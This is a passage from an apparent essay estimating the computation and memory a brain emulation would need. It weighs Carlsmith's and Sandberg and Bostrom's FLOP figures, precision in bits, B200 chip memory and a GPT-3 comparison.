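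Lowering the FLOP estimate also might not reduce the number of chips an emulation needs, because memory could be the tighter limit. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing 10^14 synapses, the low end of the count, at 42 bits each would take about 2,900 chips. At peak speed, 22 of those chips could perform 10^17 8-bit operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. Real programs run well below peak speed, but even at a hundredth of it, the arithmetic would need only about 2,200 chips.

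### Larger discounts rest on other arguments

People who expect human-level performance from far less computation mostly rely on arguments other than low precision. One argument starts at the low end of Carlsmith's count, with 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and one FLOP for each, then divides by perhaps another 100 because programmers who understood the brain's methods could implement them directly instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate the transistors of a pocket calculator multiplying them. In a related comparison, Carlsmith calculates that counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick would put the V100 at 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, 200,000 times what it can really do. The analogy is reasonable, but 100 is a guess, since nobody knows the right factor for brains.

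Reductions in the FLOP estimate for using fewer units and for using fewer bits can also conflict, because each remaining unit may need more bits. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a few thousand neighbouring neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers might replace them all. But if 1,000 noisy neurons represent one quantity and their noise is independent, their average is √1,000 ≈ 32 times as precise as a single neuron. The number that replaces them then needs about 5 more bits than the number for a single neuron.

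There is a similar disagreement about memory. If a brain's learned knowledge fits into 10 gigabytes, the low estimate, one gaming graphics card could hold all of it and read through it 100 times per second. Critics object that using such compact storage may require more computation. Language models provide a rough check. GPT-3, an early large model with 175 billion parameters, needs about 10^12 FLOP to process one token and learn from it. If the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP per second, and a tenth of it spends 0.3 seconds on a thought, that thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. By this comparison, GPT-3's compact storage doesn't seem to require extra computation, though equating a token with a thought is a stretch.

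These shortcuts don't help much with copying a particular brain, because they replace its neurons with something else. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates are more relevant to that goal, and they are higher partly because they count time steps instead of spikes. They estimate 10^18 FLOP per second for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't fit the method they use elsewhere, which would give 10^19 (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP per synapse per step × 1,000 steps per second). This tenfold discrepancy is larger than the gain from going from 16 bits to 4.
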